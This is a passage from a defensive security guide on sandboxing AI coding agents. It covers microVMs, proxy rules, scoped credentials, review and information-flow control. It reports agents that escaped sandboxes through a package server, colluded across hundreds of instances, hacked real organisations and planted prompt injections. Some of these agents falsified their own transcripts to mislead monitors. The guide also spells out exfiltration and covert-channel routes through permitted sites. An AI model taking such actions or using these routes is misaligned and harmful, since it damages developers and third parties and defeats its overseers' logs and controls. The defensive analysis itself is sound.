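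10. List the host programs and tools that act for the agent. For each, check whether it uses its own authority or only what the agent and the user are both allowed.
11. Check whether agents in other sandboxes, or outside any sandbox, will read what this agent writes.

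## Crux three: how much harm can be done with permissions the agent was given?

Suppose the agent can't escape the virtual machine or change its own access rules. The developer runs the example job in Tracekit Box, so the agent can contact the package registry, GitHub and the model's provider, and the proxy on the host adds the real GitHub token to the agent's requests. The agent can still do serious harm, because it can use each of these permissions for things other than the job.

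### Sending code to a permitted site

GitHub is probably the easiest place to send stolen code. Depending on what the token allows, the agent could paste private files into a public bug report or copy them to a new public project. The proxy would insert the token just as it does for the pull request.

An attacker may not need the developer's token. They could inject text containing a token for their own GitHub account and instructions to upload the project there. The agent would be contacting a permitted site, and the credential protections Ghosh describes cover only the developer's secrets. The same could happen at a model provider that stores files for its customers.

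Some permitted sites also pass data on to others. The Go programming language has a public module proxy that downloads packages for programmers. A Go package's name usually starts with the site that hosts it, so requesting a package at `attacker.example` can make the proxy contact that site. An agent could hide a piece of the project's code in the rest of the name. Tracekit Box includes the proxy in one of its ready-made lists of sites, and Ghosh says the only fix is to permit fewer sites.

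A company can run its own package server instead, but a server that fetches missing packages from the internet on request is also a relay. A server with a fixed set of approved packages and no internet connection is safer.

### Harmful requests with a real credential

A placeholder stops the agent from stealing a token but not from using it. decodebytes gives examples of agents that misunderstand their task, with one deleting a production database and another posting private information to a GitHub repository. In the example job, a token with broad write access might let the agent delete a colleague's branch or merge its own pull request.

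The record may not help much in working out afterwards what the agent did. When the proxy inserts a credential, Tracekit Box records the credential's name and the site. Its entry for the connection gives only the site and port. A reviewer could see that the agent used the token at api.github.com, but not whether it opened a pull request or deleted a branch.

### Code that runs after it leaves the sandbox

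Somebody will run the code in the agent's patch. Tracekit Box's consent rule for sensitive files can't cover every source file, because the agent's job is to change source files. The agent could add code to a test that reads the developer's SSH key. The microVM doesn't contain the key, but the code would work when the developer runs the tests on their laptop.

Even opening a pull request can run code. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, describes agents that used a stolen key to open a draft pull request in a private project. The project's build server automatically ran their code, which sent a signal over the network, although nobody had merged the pull request.

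Ghosh's three-job workflow for build servers keeps the agent's code out of any job where it could read a valuable secret:

| Job | What it runs | What secrets it has |
|---|---|---|
| Write the change | The agent, inside a microVM | The model's key, which stays outside the microVM |
| Test the change | The project's code, including the agent's edits | None |
| Publish the change | No code from the project | The token that can write to the project |

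In the example, the first job produces the patch. The second applies it and runs the test suite. If the agent hid a line that searches for tokens, the line runs in this second job and finds none. The third job has the token and opens the pull request, but it treats the agent's files as text and never executes them. It mustn't install the project's packages or run its scripts, since either could start the agent's code in the job that has the token.

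This arrangement protects the credentials better than it protects the code. The testing job has a copy of the project, and if its machine has an open internet connection, code the agent wrote can send that copy anywhere. The agent could also write code that makes the tests appear to pass. Once somebody merges the change, the agent's code runs with whatever permissions the project's users and servers have.

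A developer can do something similar on a laptop by running the tests in a second microVM with no credentials or network connection. That takes more effort than typing the usual command, so people may well skip it.

### What failed in three incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI then invited in METR, which evaluates AI models, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during similar tests. In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter.

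| Incident | Machine boundary | Network policy | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, July | Failed. Agents gained root access on the virtual machine around their sandbox | Failed. Agents reached the internet through a permitted package server | Many agents shared the server, and some had impossible tasks |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Not put to the test. No model deliberately tried to escape | Absent. The machines had internet access | Failed. A misunderstanding left the connection open |
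| OpenAI training run, September 20 | Ghosh mentions a "training sandbox" but no type of isolation | Failed. The filter didn't cover DNS | Ghosh reports no separate error |

OpenAI had given each test run its own container, with no direct internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package server on OpenAI's network. On July 9, two agents separately gained root access on the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. That agent then exploited Artifactory to reach the internet.

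Prasakis accurately calls this a sandbox escape, but the package server, Artifactory, seems to have mattered more than the container. Agents exploited Artifactory to reach a public website on July 8, before either of them had root access on the virtual machine. A microVM would have been harder to escape, but an agent inside a flawless one could still have sent the same requests to Artifactory. OpenAI has since required microVMs for this kind of work and removed Artifactory from it.

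The agents also misused the package server in ways that didn't require breaking into it. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents wrote their messages as folder names on the server, which took only the permissions needed to install a package. METR didn't check the claims in OpenAI's report, so the account of how the agents got out comes from OpenAI alone.

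Anthropic's case is simpler. Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they did, because Anthropic and the partner that ran the test environment had misunderstood each other. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model attacked real systems. A proxy that blocked every outside address would have prevented the attacks in all six, but a stronger virtual machine would not have helped.

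In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI so that a fictional company in the exercise would install it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner, from which it stole credentials. The model then used them to get further into that company's systems, although it had no information about the company when it uploaded the package. Installing packages doesn't require permission to publish them, so an agent's rules can allow downloads and block uploads.

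### The UK institute's test with the internet on

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in late July. It ran a cybersecurity test 122 times and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The other two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran without the classifiers that normally block misuse.

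Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, so the agents reached the internet without breaking out of their sandboxes. The agents contacted real people with malicious files and left behind accounts that later agents could reuse. They also planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, so an agent that misuses its internet access can become a source of prompt injection against other agents.

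The institute disclosed all this on August 4, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which says that the attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm.

The result is good evidence that an open internet connection is dangerous even when the sandbox works. Agents took harmful action in about 8 percent of runs without escaping the sandbox. The institute had asked these agents to solve a hacking challenge and had turned safeguards off, so the figure isn't an estimate of how often coding agents misbehave. It also combines 122 runs from seven models, so it isn't the rate for any one model.

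The test provides almost no evidence about microVMs. The agents stayed inside their sandboxes, but they already had the internet access that an escape might have given them. They could have taken the same actions from a microVM with the same connection, but not from a container with no internet access.

### Rules on methods and paths

A proxy that can read web requests can check each request's method and path as well as the site. The method is the type of request, such as GET to fetch something or POST to submit something, and the path shows what the request concerns. For the example job, the rules could allow GET requests to the registry and to this project's pages on GitHub, and POST requests only to the path that creates pull requests in this project. The agent could no longer create a public project or comment on somebody else's.

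These rules have to list what is permitted, because a list of known dangers is too easy to get around. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory. It rebuilt the server, blocked the vulnerable paths and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. Within about two days, agents found another route to the internet and another way to leave each other messages.

Agents can leak information even through a short list of permitted requests. METR reports that agents first noticed one another because the package server's cache showed what other agents had fetched. An agent could probably leave a message in the cache by requesting a package with a made-up name, and that request would look like an ordinary download.

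Some services are also hard to restrict by method and path. GitHub's GraphQL interface uses POST requests to the same path for both reading and changing data. To distinguish them, the proxy would have to interpret the body of each request, which would add code on the host that the agent could attack. And no rule of this kind can detect a secret in the text of a permitted pull request.

### Narrow, short-lived credentials

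Limits on the credential itself add protection if the proxy's rules miss something. GitHub can issue a token that covers one repository, allows only certain actions and expires soon. If the proxy lets through a request to delete another repository, GitHub refuses it. The best protection for a production database is to give the agent no credential for it.

A short token lifetime limits what an attacker can do with a stolen token after the job ends. It helps less against the agent itself, which needs a valid token while it works and can delete a branch in a second.

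Sharing a credential between agents undoes much of the benefit. Many of OpenAI's research runs used the same Artifactory credential, and the agents were exchanging messages with it as early as May. In June, the agents exploited a flaw in the server to turn this ordinary credential into an administrator's.

Agents can also find credentials that nobody gave them. One of OpenAI's agents found working credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them with other agents. Limiting the developer's own token doesn't stop an agent from using credentials like these. The network rules have to block the sites where they would work, but they can't block a site the job needs. If the job needs GitHub, for example, the proxy could refuse any request there that doesn't use the developer's placeholder token. That would also stop the agent from uploading the project to an attacker's account.

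### Review and records

A person can catch some harmful requests that the rules allow. In the example job, a colleague will probably review the pull request before merging it and could find malicious code then. But the review comes too late if the pull request is public and contains private data, or if the build server has already run the code.

People also see warning signs and misjudge them. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network. The staff on call traced the activity to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

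OpenAI also has a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments on recorded runs from the break-in, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. That is encouraging, and unlike a human reviewer, the model doesn't get tired. But these were recordings of past attacks, and an agent that knows about the reviewer may phrase its requests differently.

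Records help people find out what happened, provided the agent can't write them. decodebytes points out that a log kept by an untrusted process is only that process's account of what it did. The Hugging Face agents tried to falsify their records. METR found that the agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran. It also found some successful falsification, all of it small in scale, in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements can be true if they refer to different logs, so an operator would want to know which log a reviewer is reading.

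Somebody also has to read the records. Anthropic found its incidents in late July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The earliest had happened in April. The two affected organizations Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. Good records made the review possible, but they didn't prevent any of the harm.

### Tracking where data came from

The rules so far apply to each request separately. With information-flow control, whether a request is allowed also depends on what the agent has read. For example, the agent could send a public web page to a public site but couldn't send a private file there.

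Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply this idea to language-model agents. Their system, FIDES, gives every piece of data two labels. The integrity label records whether the data comes from a trusted source, and the confidentiality label can list who may read it. When the model has several pieces of data in its context (the text it is currently working from), the labels combine cautiously. The context is untrusted if any piece is, and its permitted readers are only those who may read every piece:

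*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

This applies the narrowing rule to data instead of permissions. Before each tool call, a program separate from the model checks the labels. It can refuse any consequential action, such as sending an email, when the context is untrusted. It can also refuse to send data to a group of recipients *P* unless all of them are in *R*, the set of permitted readers (*P* ⊆ *R*).

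In the coding job, suppose the private source code has the label "trusted, readable by the team" and a stranger's bug report has the label "untrusted, readable by everyone". After the agent reads both, its context is untrusted and readable only by the team. Everyone could read a public pull request, so the check blocks it, whatever instructions the bug report contained.

However, the integrity rule would also refuse a private pull request, because the agent has read a stranger's text. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the agent from doing most of the job. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted data from the main model. The program stores the data in a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing its contents. If the model needs a fact from the hidden text, a second model with no access to tools reads it and answers in a fixed format, such as a choice from a short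 list. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't use it to deliver new instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks on agents that use tools. With suitable policies, it stopped every attack. With the policy checks turned off, attacks succeeded against every design they tested, including FIDES, so the protection came from the checks rather than from hiding the data. Under the same checks, FIDES completed 8 percent more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16 percent more when both used OpenAI's o1. These are old models, and newer ones may cope better with hidden data.

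The method suits some tasks much better than others. Costa and colleagues distinguish tasks that an agent can complete with the same steps whatever the data contain from tasks in which the data determine the steps. Forwarding a report to a manager is the first kind of task. Fixing a bug is the second, because the agent has to understand the bug report and the test's output to know what to change, and it can rarely learn enough from a choice from a short list.

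A microVM makes precise labels harder to maintain. One shell command in the guest can read a hundred files and mix their contents, and none of this is visible to the host. To be safe, the host would have to treat anything leaving the guest as if it might contain anything that went in. It would then have to give the whole guest one label and block every public destination once private code was inside. That would include the package registry, so the developer would have to install the package before copying in the project, or use an offline package server.

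Information-flow control also misses some leaks. The checks that Costa and colleagues analyze track data passed directly from one place to another, but they don't fully cover information that an agent reveals through its choices. For example, an agent could contact one permitted site to signal "yes" and another to signal "no".

The largest difference from the designs in earlier sections is that Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trustworthy and that attackers control only some of the data it reads. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, keeps this assumption and also assumes that the tools are trustworthy. The confidentiality check would still restrain a model that pursues the wrong goal, because the program works out the labels without relying on the model. The integrity check would not restrain such a model if it had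 read only trusted data, because its context would still count as trusted. An agent that misreads its user's instructions and deletes the wrong branch would pass both checks.
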